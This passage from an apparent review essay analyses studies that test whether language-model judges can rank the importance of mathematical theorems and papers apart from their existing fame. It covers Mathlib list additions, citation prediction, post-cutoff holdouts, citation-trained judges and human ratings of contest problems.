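| Results in papers from November 2025 to August 2026 | mostly in the paper itself | in the paper itself | by the authors, in the introduction |

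### Later additions to Mathlib's lists

Mathlib keeps a complete record of its edits, so Gangloff could reconstruct the library and its four lists as they stood on four cut dates. For each date, he fitted the profile to the theorems then on the lists and used it to rank the theorems in the library that were not yet listed. A theorem counts as selected if a list linked to it after the cut date, up to the version of Mathlib used in the study. The judge rated the same theorems without any fitting.

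| Cut date | Added later | Profile | Judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 90 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| July 2024 | 104 | 0.853 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| January 2025 | 133 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| July 2025 | 46 | 0.802 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

The profile places the later additions at a median between the 87th and 89th percentiles, and the judge does better at every date. Combining the two does about as well as the judge alone. For these AUROCs, Gangloff compares theorems across the whole library instead of within subfields, so a predictor can score higher by favouring the subfields from which the lists draw most. The AUROCs are therefore not comparable with the judge's earlier 0.814 on listed theorems.

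The profile might have benefited from hindsight, because its features come from the current library and contributors may have rewritten a theorem's statement or proof after it became prominent. Gangloff therefore repeated the test on theorems whose source text had not changed since the cut date, between 52% and 74% of the total. The profile scored slightly higher on these (0.817 to 0.880), as did the judge (0.877 to 0.915), so later rewriting doesn't explain the results. The check is small, with only 23 to 54 later additions at each date. Both versions of the test also leave out every theorem that contributors had renamed or moved, about half of the library at each date.

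The judge dates from 2024, so its training data may include some of the additions made after the two 2024 cuts, but not those made after the 2025 cuts. The judge leads the profile by 0.058 and 0.038 at the 2024 cuts and by 0.032 and 0.043 at the 2025 cuts, so the lead remains even when the training data can't include the additions. The lead at the final cut is uncertain because the judge's 0.845 falls within the profile's 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.86.

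Older versions of the lists could still help the judge predict later additions. Gangloff acknowledges that the judge's training data may include Mathlib's list files. He counts a theorem as listed only when its entry links to a proof in Mathlib, but the entry can be much older than the link. For example, Wiedijk's list names all 100 theorems, whether or not anyone has proved them in Lean. Training on that list exposes a model to the theorems' names before anyone adds the links.

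Even without the list files, fame could produce these scores, because most of the additions are classical theorems. Those the judge ranks highest include Roth's theorem and the Cauchy–Davenport, Erdős–Ko–Rado and corners theorems. Klaus Roth proved in 1953 that a set of whole numbers with positive density must contain three evenly spaced members, but the list linked to his theorem only recently. Gangloff concludes that the test forecasts curation more than the course of research.

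A judge that used only fame could score well. Suppose 70% of the later additions and 1% of the other unlisted theorems are already famous, and the judge ranks every famous theorem above every obscure one, with ties inside each group. It orders 0.70 × 0.99 = 69.3% of the pairs correctly and ties 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 30.4% of them. Ties count half, so its AUROC is 0.693 + 0.152 = 0.845, the same as the real judge's score at the last cut. The two percentages are invented, but they are plausible enough that a score in this range isn't evidence against fame as the explanation.

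The profile's results are more informative. A predictor fitted to earlier lists identifies later additions fairly well from their statements and proofs, although its surprisal features partly reflect familiarity. Curators therefore seem to have applied much the same standards in 2025 as before.

### Results that later papers cite

For the second test, Gangloff used citations to study theorems that never reach a list of landmarks. The test drew on 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018 on arXiv, a preprint server. When a later paper refers to "Theorem 3.2" of one of these, its authors have picked out that theorem from everything else in the paper. Gangloff searched 487,233 citing sentences and found 16,032 that cite a single work and give the number of a result.

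It was not always clear which result a cited number referred to. The source files lacked the opening lines that set how theorems are numbered, so Gangloff tried eight numbering schemes on each paper. He kept the one that best matched the kinds of result named in the citations. For example, a citation of "Theorem 3.2" should point to a theorem, not a lemma. In citing papers not used to choose the scheme, the kind of result matched 64% of the time, compared with 35% for a result chosen at random. Some citations therefore probably count towards the wrong result.

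The final comparison covers about 96,000 results from 4,244 papers, each of which contains both cited and uncited results. Later papers cite 8.5% of the results by number. Gangloff computes each AUROC within a paper.

| Predictor of later citation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the introduction states the result | 0.588 |
| Kind of result (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma) | 0.611 |
| Introduction and kind together | 0.625 |
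| Profile | 0.569 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.591 |
| Profile and judge together | 0.601 |

The authors' own choices are the best predictor, ahead of the judge and the profile combined. Adding the judge and the profile to them raises the AUROC by 0.025. The low scores are not mainly due to wrong numbering, since the judge and profile together reach 0.602 on the 1,128 papers with unambiguous numbering, almost the same as before.

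Comparing results within a paper removes several sources of fame. The results share the same authors, date and general topic, so an author's reputation gives no theorem an advantage over the others. Some results are still more visible, because many readers look only at the introduction. Gangloff therefore also compared only results in the introduction. The judge and the profile still predicted which of these later papers would cite, but with an AUROC of only 0.573.

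For the judge, however, this is not a true temporal holdout, because many of the citations probably came before its training, even though they came after the papers they cite. Gangloff does not separate these earlier citations from the later ones. The judge may have trained on a paper containing "we use Theorem 3.2 of [12]", but any benefit must have been small, since its AUROC is only 0.591. Few of the cited results have much of a reputation for the judge to have learned anyway. About 10,200 matched references cover roughly 8,200 different results, an average of little more than one reference per result.

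The method is also likely to miss famous theorems, because authors usually cite them by name, and a mention of "the Green–Tao theorem" without a number doesn't count. Favouring famous results would therefore do little to raise a judge's score and might even lower it. The test measures whether a judge can predict which ordinary results other authors will use. This is an imperfect measure of importance, since authors often cite a technical lemma only because their proof needs it.

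Authors and later users seem to agree on which results matter. Gangloff fitted the profile and judge to predict which results appear in introductions, then used the same weights to predict citations. The AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.601 for weights fitted directly to citations. This agreement is useful for the third test, which uses only introductions.

### Papers posted after the judge's release

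The third test is the cleanest because all its papers were posted after the release of the judge and of the models that supply the surprisal scores. Gangloff downloaded 3,150 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026. In 1,418 of them, the introduction states some of the paper's results but not all. A result counts as selected if it appears in the introduction, and the judge's task is to rank it above the other theorems, propositions and corollaries in the same paper. These 1,418 papers contain 21,532 candidates, or about 15 per paper.

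Gangloff then compared the scores with those for the 2010–2018 papers in the same categories. If the judge had found main results by remembering the older papers, it should have done worse on the new ones.

| Predictor | Older papers | Recent papers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.674 | 0.702 | +0.027 (0.013 to 0.039) |
| Profile | 0.526 | 0.590 | +0.064 (0.049 to 0.080) |

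Both predictors did better on the recent papers. Profile weights fitted to the older papers worked almost as well on the recent ones (0.587) as weights fitted to the recent papers (0.590). Gangloff concludes that neither predictor relies on memory of the papers. This is plainly right for the recent papers, since the judge can't remember a paper that did not exist when it was trained. It still reaches 0.702 on them, which is the strongest evidence in the study that it can rank unfamiliar results.

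The comparison with the older papers is less conclusive because the two samples differ in quality. The older papers come from RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models. RedPajama includes each paper's main file but not the other files it loads, so proofs and cross-references are often missing. The recent papers are complete. Gangloff argues that both predictors improved because the features are more accurate when the whole paper is available.

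That explanation doesn't fit the judge well, because its prompt includes only the statement of each result. A missing proof doesn't change the prompt, although a missing file can change which results the judge ranks. Something else probably made the recent papers easier for the judge, such as a change in how mathematicians write introductions or in which papers met the selection rules.

Incomplete proofs may not explain the profile's improvement either, because Gangloff may have left the proof features out of this comparison. The profile's 0.526 looks like a score from statement features alone, which reach 0.529 on the full set of older papers, while proof features alone reach 0.626.

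The judge could have improved on the recent papers even if it lost an advantage from memory. If memory added 0.02 to its AUROC only on the older papers, and the recent papers were easier by 0.047 for unrelated reasons, its AUROC would rise by 0.027, which is what Gangloff found. The judge's lead over the profile fell from 0.148 to 0.112, as it would if the judge had lost help from memory. But this doesn't show that memory mattered, because whatever helped the profile may not have helped the judge. Downloading complete files for the older papers and repeating the comparison would at least remove the difference in completeness between the samples.

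Even a perfect comparison of this kind wouldn't show whether fame raises the judge's ratings, because it tests memory of particular papers, and very few results in an ordinary paper are famous. A judge that added three points to the rating of every landmark theorem would get almost the same scores as one that didn't, since neither sample contains many landmarks. The finding that papers from 2010–2018 gave the judge no visible advantage therefore doesn't carry over to Roth's theorem, which appears in textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias.

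Fame may still affect how the judge ranks results in some recent papers, since a paper from 2026 can prove a conjecture from 1960. Its introduction will state that theorem, and a judge that recognizes the conjecture can rank the theorem above the paper's other results without assessing any of them. Gangloff does not report how many of the 1,418 papers settle a known problem. The share is probably small, but it would be worth checking whether the 0.702 stays about the same without them.

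The judge may also be responding to presentation. Authors write the theorems in an introduction for readers who haven't seen the rest of the paper, so they spell out the hypotheses and avoid notation defined elsewhere in the paper. A later result may begin "Under the assumptions of Section 4". A judge could tell the two apart by noticing which makes sense on its own. Gangloff accepts that authors' choices partly reflect presentation, and he did not rewrite the statements into a common style.

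### A holdout without reputations

A decisive test would need statements that are new by all three dates. The experimenter would take theorems and conjectures first written after the judge's training cutoff and check that none settles, restates or slightly changes a known problem. Mathematicians in the relevant area would then rate them within weeks, before citations, talks or news coverage could give any of them a reputation. The raters should not consult a language model. They should also not see the authors' names, since a theorem by a famous author already has some fame when it appears.

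Gangloff recommends asking experts to compare matched pairs, as Quaresma and Graziani did in a survey about geometric theorems. Both statements in a pair should come from the same subfield, have similar lengths and be equally self-contained, so that the judge can't succeed by spotting which one an author had polished for an introduction. Quaresma and Graziani's survey found six aspects of interest, including historical or pedagogical relevance. A new statement has no history, so raters should score depth, surprise and usefulness separately from historical relevance.

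Parts of this design already exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems sorted into tiers of significance based on the opinions of mathematicians, mainly its editorial board. Any reputation an open problem already has may affect both the mathematicians and the model, but the procedure would work equally well for new statements. ProofAtlas publishes dated editions with fixed ranks, so nobody can change a problem's rank after it is solved. A holdout should fix the experts' and the judge's ratings in the same way.

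There is also a precedent outside mathematics, a 2024 experiment by Gu and Krenn that Gangloff cites. In it, GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would find interesting with an AUROC of about 0.67, while a model trained on the experts' ratings reached 0.64. Gu and Krenn had generated the ideas with a language model, so the ideas had no reputation. A similar score on new theorems would show a modest ability to judge importance.

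Such a test would have to be fairly large. With 100 statements that experts rate as important and 100 that they don't, a judge with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77, by the standard formula for the error of an AUROC. That is enough to rule out chance but not to show that the judge does slightly worse on new statements than on old ones, because the difference between two tests of that size is uncertain by about 0.10 either way. With 1,000 statements in each group, that uncertainty falls to about 0.03.

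The experts' agreement with one another would also matter, because it limits how well any judge can do. If two specialists choose the same statement in only 70% of pairs, a judge that matches one of them 68% of the time agrees with that specialist nearly as often as the other specialist does. The same 68% would be disappointing if the specialists agreed on 95% of pairs.

Early ratings can be wrong about a result's lasting value. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, points out in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that the significance of many mathematical ideas became apparent only decades later. But waiting that long to rate results would let reputations form, which would bring the confound back for any model trained in the meantime. A conjecture generator also has to keep or discard each statement on the day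 it writes it, and the best available standard is a good mathematician's judgment on the same day.

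## A judge trained on citation counts and tested on later papers

Gangloff used general-purpose models to judge importance, without training them for the task. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains eight judges, each from a different open-weight model, and uses citation counts as the measure of importance. The judges compare whole papers instead of theorems. Some of the test papers date from 2025, after the period the training pairs cover. The paper came out in March, and a later revision enlarged the tests.

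### Training on pairs

Tong and colleagues pair papers posted on arXiv through 2024. Both papers in a pair belong to the same subcategory, such as number theory, and appeared at around the same time, so neither wins merely by being older or in a field that cites more. The paper with more citations is the right answer. To leave out near-ties, they keep a pair only if the higher count c₁ and the lower count c₂ satisfy

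c₁ − c₂ ≥ 8 and (c₁ − c₂) / c₁ ≥ 0.3.

A pair of papers with 10 and 2 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not. This leaves 720,341 training pairs. About 83% are in physics and only 4.5% in mathematics, so the judges mostly learn what physicists cite.

A judge sees the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, without the authors' names. The prompt asks which paper has the higher citation count, and the judge reasons in writing before answering A or B. In training, the model answers each question eight times. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group:

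advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes answers like the right ones more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so an argument about the strength of a theorem gets the same reward as an argument about a fashionable topic if both lead to the same answer.

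### Right in both orders

Language models often favour the option listed first. Tong and colleagues therefore ask each test question twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and give credit only if the judge picks the more-cited paper both times. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and a judge that always picks the first paper scores zero.

Some of the gains from training are therefore gains in consistency. In an earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, scored 10.7% on mathematics before training and 73.0% afterwards. The first score is far worse than guessing, so the untrained model must often have changed its answer when the order changed or failed to give a usable one, and the 62-point gain is not all improvement in taste.

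Swap-consistent accuracy also tends to be lower than an AUROC would be on the same pairs. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and changes its answer on the other 20%. Its swap-consistent accuracy is 60%, but the AUROC counts the last group as ties, worth half each, which gives 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. However, the rule against near-ties makes these tests easier than one with every possible pair, so the percentages aren't comparable with Gangloff's figures.

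### The mathematics results

The ordinary test has 1,000 pairs, none containing a paper used to train the judges. Based on the percentages, about 204 are in mathematics. The later test has 904 pairs of papers from 2025, including 104 pairs in mathematics, and uses citation counts from July 22, 2026. The table gives the mathematics scores of two trained judges. The intervals come from the standard formula for a difference between two proportions.

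| Base model | Released | Ordinary test | 2025 test | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 82.8% | 89.4% | +6.6 (−1 to +14) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 86.8% | 73.1% | −13.7 (−23 to −4) |

The Qwen3 judge's rise could be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 judge's fall probably isn't, although one fall that large is less surprising among eight judges evaluated on both tests than it would be with only one judge.

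The ordinary test requires the papers in each pair to differ by at least 32 citations. For the 2025 test, Tong and colleagues lowered that minimum to 12 in mathematics and still could not fill their quota of 200 pairs. In computer science and physics, they kept the minimum at 32 and filled a quota of 300 pairs each. Pairs with closer counts are harder to judge, and a count taken 7 to 18 months after publication is a noisy predictor of a mathematics paper's eventual total. Either could explain why the Qwen2.5 judge did worse.

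Neither explains the difference between the two judges, since both faced the same 104 pairs. The Qwen3 judge got 93 right and the Qwen2.5 judge got 76. Because the Qwen3 judge made only 11 mistakes, there are at most 11 pairs that only the Qwen2.5 judge got right, and in that case there are 28 that only the Qwen3 judge got right. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in a hundred times. The difference is probably real, and the most obvious explanation is that the two models were released a year apart.

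The earlier version of the study is not informative about 2025 mathematics papers. All its scores on them are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were nine pairs and that a single answer moved a score by 11 points. Its ordinary test had about 122 mathematics pairs, on which training raised the Qwen3-4B judge's score from 65.6% to 74.6% and the Qwen2.5-32B judge's from 61.5% to 77.9%.

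### Which models could have seen the 2025 papers?

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 has a training cutoff of December 2023 and that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Tong and colleagues use release dates instead. The Qwen2.5 models came out on September 19, 2024, and Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024, so their training data contains none of the 2025 pairs. The two Qwen3 models came out on July 30 and August 6, 2025, and their training data may include papers from the first half of that year.

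In the table, the model that could have seen the papers improved, while the model that couldn't have seen them got worse, as we would expect if seeing the papers helped. But the models also differ in size and generation, and two models are too few to tell which of these differences explains the results.

Tong and colleagues check for prior exposure to the papers by splitting the 2025 pairs around the release of the Qwen3 models. Across all fields, the Qwen3-4B judge scored 80.9% on 638 pairs from January to July and 80.4% on 194 pairs from September to December. The larger Qwen3 judge scored 83.4% and 81.4% on the same two sets. On the later pairs, where memory of the papers can't help, training raised both models' scores by 11.9 points.

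The check is less decisive about exposure in mathematics. With 194 later pairs, the difference between the two periods is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so exposure could still give a modest advantage. Tong and colleagues don't split the check by field. If the mathematics pairs are spread over the year like the rest, only about 22 date from September or later, which is too few to support a conclusion. A better use of the data would be to test whether the Qwen3 judges' lead over the Qwen2.5 judges shrinks after August, since both groups rate the same papers.

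*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a model could gain from reading a paper before anyone has cited it. Shen and colleagues asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers, and found a rank correlation of 0.15 between each paper's average score and its citations in May 2026. For papers from 2024, most of which had at most two citations by the models' training cutoffs, the correlation was 0.19. The models can't have memorized citations that didn't exist yet, so Shen and colleagues attribute the correlation to early exposure: papers that people discuss at once appear more often in the training text, and people later cite them more.

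The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in rank. Shen and colleagues also treat the lower correlation for 2023 papers (0.06) as meaningful, but with 134 papers from one year and 415 from the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Their sample title question contains the paper's title, so those questions may test very little. If mathematics is similar, early exposure could have helped the Qwen3 judges a little, but it is unlikely to explain a 16-point lead.

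Few other studies test models on papers that came out after their training data in a way that helps with mathematics. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 fields including mathematics, but its citation pairs come from 2001 to 2020, so current models have had years of text from which to learn the reputations of the more-cited papers. *ForeCite* (2025) has a proper holdout, with a model released in 2022 predicting the citation rates of later papers. Its predictions got worse after about a month, which fits a change in what people are talking about better than a change in what makes research good.

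### What the judges seem to have learned

Tong and colleagues print reasoning in which one judge openly recognises papers. On the ordinary test, it prefers the paper introducing the software library Open3D to another 2018 paper on three-dimensional data, and its reasoning includes the claim that the Open3D paper has over 10,000 citations on Google Scholar. For a pair of physics papers from 2010, it favours a method that "has become a standard tool". Neither claim could have come from a title and abstract written at the time. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answers, but this judge clearly had information about the papers' reputations.

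The judge has no such history for papers from 2025, but it can use the fame of a paper's subject. Given Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper on extracting structured information from text, it chooses the Gemini report and mentions the "brand power" behind it. Tong and colleagues count this correct prediction as a success, but it is a prediction about attention and requires no memory of the paper itself.

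One of the printed cases compares two pure mathematics papers from 2014. *Yoneda lemma for complete Segal spaces* extends a basic result of category theory to a more general setting. *On purity and applications to coderived and singularity categories* has a title that few people outside the area could explain. The judge built on Qwen3-4B chose the Yoneda paper. Its reasoning describes the Yoneda lemma as one of the most important results in category theory and states that many authors have cited this version. The other paper has more citations, and the larger Qwen3 judge picked it. The small judge seems to have given the Yoneda paper credit for the fame of the lemma in its title. The same problem arose with the conjecture about Yang–Mills theory, but here the citation record shows the mistake.

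Two results from the earlier version suggest that the judges need little mathematics to do well. First, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 73.0% after training, within 5 points of the 32-billion-parameter judge and level with Gemini 3 Pro, which had no special training. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B solves fewer than half the problems on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and is unlikely to follow an abstract about triangulated categories. Second, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 78.7% on mathematics after training on computer science pairs alone, compared with 77.9% after training on every field.

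Tong and colleagues take the transfer between fields as evidence of a general sense of scientific value, and that may be part of the explanation. For both Qwen3 models, training on every field did work better in mathematics than training on computer science alone. But an abstract also shows how broad its topic is, how many people work on it and whether it offers a tool that others can use. These features attract citations in any field, and a small model can detect them without assessing the theorems.

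Two tests control for particular sources of fame. In the first, both papers in each of the 541 pairs are by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subcategory, so the author's reputation can't decide between them. The second uses 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts a separate language model measured as close in meaning, which reduces the advantage of a popular topic. The judge could still remember the papers in either test, because the same-author pairs date from 2015 to 2024 and the similar-topic pairs come from the same pool as the ordinary test. The 2025 pairs remain better evidence on the recognition confound.

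### Citations are a record of attention

Even a judge with no memory of the test papers would have learned to predict fame, because citation counts partly measure it. Researchers can cite only papers they have noticed. In some fields, papers that appear at the top of arXiv's daily announcement by accident later receive more citations than papers lower on the same list.

A simple model gives a sense of what this costs. Suppose that citations are the sum of two independent, normally distributed quantities with equal variance, one for a paper's importance and one for attention it gets for other reasons. The correlation ρ between citations and importance is then 1/√2, or 0.71. A judge that predicted citations perfectly would put a random pair in the right order of importance with probability

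1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%.

On the remaining quarter of pairs, the judge is rewarded for picking the less important paper, so more training data can't fix these errors. The equal split is invented, and nobody knows the true proportions for mathematics.

There is evidence that citation counts and expert judgments of importance differ. From 1993 to 2004, experts at *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers nearly everything published in the field, chose especially important articles for featured reviews. Fewer than 0.13% of reviewed articles received one, and the experts chose them soon after publication, before citations could influence the choice. *Citations versus expert opinions* (Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues, 2020) compared these articles with the most cited ones and concluded that the two methods select largely independent sets. This is more striking because Smolinsky and colleagues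 also argue that mathematicians cite for a narrower range of reasons than other researchers do, which ought to make citations a cleaner signal.

Li, Zeng and Fan (2025), in *Societal citations undermine the function of the science reward system*, study this question using Metamath, where one theorem links to another only if its proof uses it. Theorems that score higher on disruption, a measure of originality, also tend to be used in more later proofs, with a correlation of 0.19. Among mathematics papers, the correlation between disruption and citations is 0.03. Li and colleagues also fit a simulation in which about 61% of citations in mathematics are social. That figure deserves little weight, because the simulation counts a citation as social whenever a paper copies it from the neighbours of another paper it cites, and such a citation can have a good mathematical reason.

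*Citation Statistics* (2009), a report by mathematical scientists, warns that low citation counts leave mathematics especially open to misuse of citation figures. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025) describes how a few practices, such as excessive self-citation, can skew these figures. One energetic research group could create a gap of 12 citations. Language models may also start to influence the counts. According to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), the papers that models cite have 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people choose for the same purpose. This difference hardly affects a comparison between two papers too new for the models to know, but it could carry the models' preference for well-known papers into the training labels of later judges.

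Tong and colleagues defend citations as a "community verdict" that builds up as researchers use and extend one another's work. They appeal to David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. The defence is reasonable, since no panel of experts could rate 700,000 pairs and a paper that hundreds of mathematicians have built on is probably worth something. But Hume trusts the verdict because the judges are qualified and reach it by looking at the work, whereas authors often find their references in other people's reference lists. The defence is also stronger for a long citation record than for a short one. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years and acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly, yet the 2025 labels rest on at most 18 months of citations.

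Peer review provides their best evidence that the judges learned more than citation habits. In the earlier version, training on citations raised the Qwen2.5-32B judge's accuracy from 58.4% to 84.8% at predicting which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had the higher review scores. Reviewers read the paper, so their scores are closer to a judgment of quality than citation counts are. But the pairs are easy, with a median difference of about 6 points on a ten-point scale, and the result doesn't show that the judge would agree with referees of mathematics.

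The choice of target matters most once a judge guides what a machine proposes. Tong and colleagues use a trained judge to reward a second model for research ideas the judge predicts will attract citations. A panel of three language models then chose that model's ideas over those of the same model without this training in about four out of five comparisons. One of the three explained its choice by describing the winning idea as more elegant and "better-branded".

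## Comparing known statements with newly written ones

A temporal holdout depends on mathematicians producing something new, but an experimenter can also write new statements for the test. These statements have no fame because nobody has praised, cited or listed them. If a judge's ratings match people's ratings for known statements but not for new ones, the match may come from text about the known statements in the judge's training data.

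The most direct comparison uses ratings on a common scale. Suppose people give a set of well-known theorems an average of 70 out of 100 and a set of fresh ones 60, while a judge gives them 80 and 62. The judge's extra generosity toward the known theorems is

(80 − 70) − (62 − 60) = 8 points.

The human ratings are needed because the known theorems may be better. The 8 points measure the effect of fame only if fame doesn't also raise the human ratings, and if no other difference between the two sets affects the judge more or less than it affects people. Both conditions are hard to meet. Two experiments have used a similar design, though neither was meant to measure fame.

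### Contest problems with hand-written variants

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models and people find the same mathematics problems interesting. They took eight problems from the AMC 8 and AMC 12, two American school contests, and wrote a variant of each by hand. Four of the pairs are shortened below.

| Original | Variant | Change |
|---|---|---|
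| What is the least number of two-digit numbers that add up to 2024? | The same question for 500 | Smaller number |
| Lucius counts backward by 7s from 100. What is his 10th number? | What is his 5th number? | Smaller number |
| The 1013th person from the left of a line is the 1010th from the right. How long is the line? | The 1013th person from one end is the 1010th from the other | Vaguer wording |
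| Find the area of a triangle inside a rectangle | Find the sum of that area and another triangle's | Extra step |

There were also two control problems without variants: "What is 28 + 13?" and a system of equations meant to be interesting.

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform. Each person rated the two controls and one problem from each pair. They had to think about a problem for at least a minute before rating how interesting and difficult it was from 0 to 100, and they could interpret "interesting" however they liked. The researchers gave the same questions to twelve models from five families, usually 20 times per problem.

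Agreement between people and models was fairly high. Mishra and colleagues measured it with R², the square of the correlation between the average human rating and the average model rating of each problem. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, with Mistral's models agreeing most closely with people. When they split the human raters into random halves, the R² between the halves was 0.72 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.87).

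A model that scores 0.78 hasn't outdone people, because an average over half the raters is noisier than an average over all of them. With the standard correction for this noise, a judge that perfectly matched the average person's taste would score about 0.92.

The controls may also account for much of the agreement. Mishra and colleagues appear to include them among the 18 problems in the calculation, and one of them, 28 + 13, is obviously dull. Suppose people's ratings of the other 16 problems are unrelated to a model's, with each set averaging 55 and having a standard deviation of 10. If people and the model both give one control a 5 and the other an 80, the R² over all 18 problems is 0.43. The real controls may have been less extreme, but an R² of 0.48 could reflect little more than agreement about them.

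### What the pairs could show about fame

Mishra and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the originals and the variants, since they wrote the variants to make the set more diverse. People rated both versions, so the data would allow the comparison. Those human ratings would be essential because five of the eight variants use smaller numbers or remove a step, and a judge could reasonably find them less interesting than the originals.

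Eight pairs would give only a rough answer. If the extra points a judge gave the original varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 10, the average would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. The comparison could therefore detect a large effect but not one of 3 or 4 points.

The variants are also only partly new. A model that has memorized the question about Lucius's 10th number will recognize the one about his 5th. Later models may also have trained on the variants themselves, since Mishra and colleagues published all 18 problems.

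The larger limitation is that contest problems have little fame. A model may have read an original many times, because websites collect these problems with their solutions, but hardly anyone describes a question about counting backward as a landmark. If a judge favoured the originals, that would be evidence that it prefers familiar text. Even a judge that didn't favour them could still rate Fermat's little theorem by its reputation.

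Memory can't explain all of the agreement, because Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the models tested, came out in 2023, and the problem about 2024 presumably comes from a contest held around that year.

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who are much stronger mathematicians. Each rated four problems from the shortlists of past olympiads. Because most problems received only one or two ratings, the study compares people's and models' reasons for finding problems interesting rather than their ratings of each problem.

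The listed reasons for finding a problem interesting included that it "seems very different from any problem I've seen before", and the reasons for finding one uninteresting included having seen very similar problems. Recognizing a contest problem can therefore make it seem less interesting, whereas recognizing a theorem usually brings a good reputation to mind. None of the listed reasons mentions reputation, although contestants could add their own. The reasons they gave most often for interest were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution.

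The models' ratings of these reasons varied much less than the contestants'. When asked 50 times how important a reason was, most models used only one or two points on the four-point scale, while the contestants used all four. Mishra and colleagues conclude that even when models and people both rate a problem as interesting, their ratings of the reasons mostly differ.

### Difficulty as a substitute for interest

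A judge can agree with people on new items without having good taste, because it may rely on a property other than fame, such as difficulty. Mishra and colleagues calculated the R² between each person's ratings of interest and difficulty. It averaged 0.47 and varied widely from person to person. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, it was between 0.90 and 0.96. Among the other models, only Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 4 Scout were below 0.80.

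Some of this gap may be a statistical effect. Each human figure comes from one person's ten ratings, but the model figures may use the average of a model's 20 answers to each question, which would reduce random variation and so raise the correlation. Even so, values above 0.9 mean that the models' ratings of interest contained little information beyond their ratings of difficulty.

A judge that rated only difficulty would treat originals and variants alike, because it can assess the difficulty of a problem it has never seen. It would pass a test for dependence on fame, but it would be a poor critic for a conjecture generator because it would give high ratings to long, tedious calculations. Newly written statements can show that a judge doesn't depend on fame, but experimenters need other controls to identify the basis of its ratings.

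### Problems written by models

In a later revision, Mishra and colleagues asked Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen 235B Thinking and OpenAI's o3 to write 30 interesting competition problems each. They removed 12 invalid problems, all from Mistral's model. New Prolific participants, who didn't know that models had written the problems, rated 24 of the rest, with 15 people rating each problem. Average interest was about the same for all three models, between 59 and 63 out of 100.

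The models that agreed best with people on the human-written problems did not agree best on the generated ones. Across models, the correlation between agreement on the two sets was −0.45 (p = 0.165). That p-value corresponds to eleven models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.83 to 0.21. The data make a strong positive correlation unlikely but don't establish a negative one.

Agreement with the human ratings was also much lower on the generated problems. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.34 (interval about −0.08 to 0.65), whereas the R² values for the human-written problems correspond to correlations between 0.69 and 0.88.

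Fame is an unlikely explanation for this drop, although judges that depend on fame would produce the same pattern. Eight of the 18 human-written problems were variants that Mishra and colleagues had just written. If fame were responsible, agreement should already have been poor on those eight, and the whole set would have had difficulty reaching 0.78. Reporting agreement separately for the originals and the variants would settle this.

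Several other explanations are at least as plausible:

- All the generated problems came from requests for interesting ones, so they probably differ less in quality than a set that includes 28 + 13. Small differences are harder to rank.
- The human averages are noisy. Their 95% intervals typically extend 10 to 15 points either way, while the averages that Mishra and colleagues print run from 43.5 to 82.6.
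- The link between difficulty and interest may be weaker for generated problems, which would hurt any judge that relies on difficulty.
- Generated problems may be of a different kind. On a map that places similar texts close together, they mostly formed separate clusters from the AMC problems, and Mishra and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the drop.

A problem that a model has just written may not be new. One problem o3 wrote is to count the integers n from 1 to 2023 for which n + 2023 divides n³ + 2023. A well-known problem from the 1986 American Invitational Mathematics Examination is to find the largest n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. The two have almost the same solution. An experimenter who uses generated problems should therefore search for close relatives of each one before calling it new.

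The human ratings are not fully reliable either. The problem with the second-highest average rating in one batch, 75.3, gives two pairs of equations and asks for the remainder when d is divided by i. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so there is no whole-number remainder. If raters found this problem more interesting than most of the sound ones, a judge that disagreed with them might have been right.

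### A real theorem among its variants

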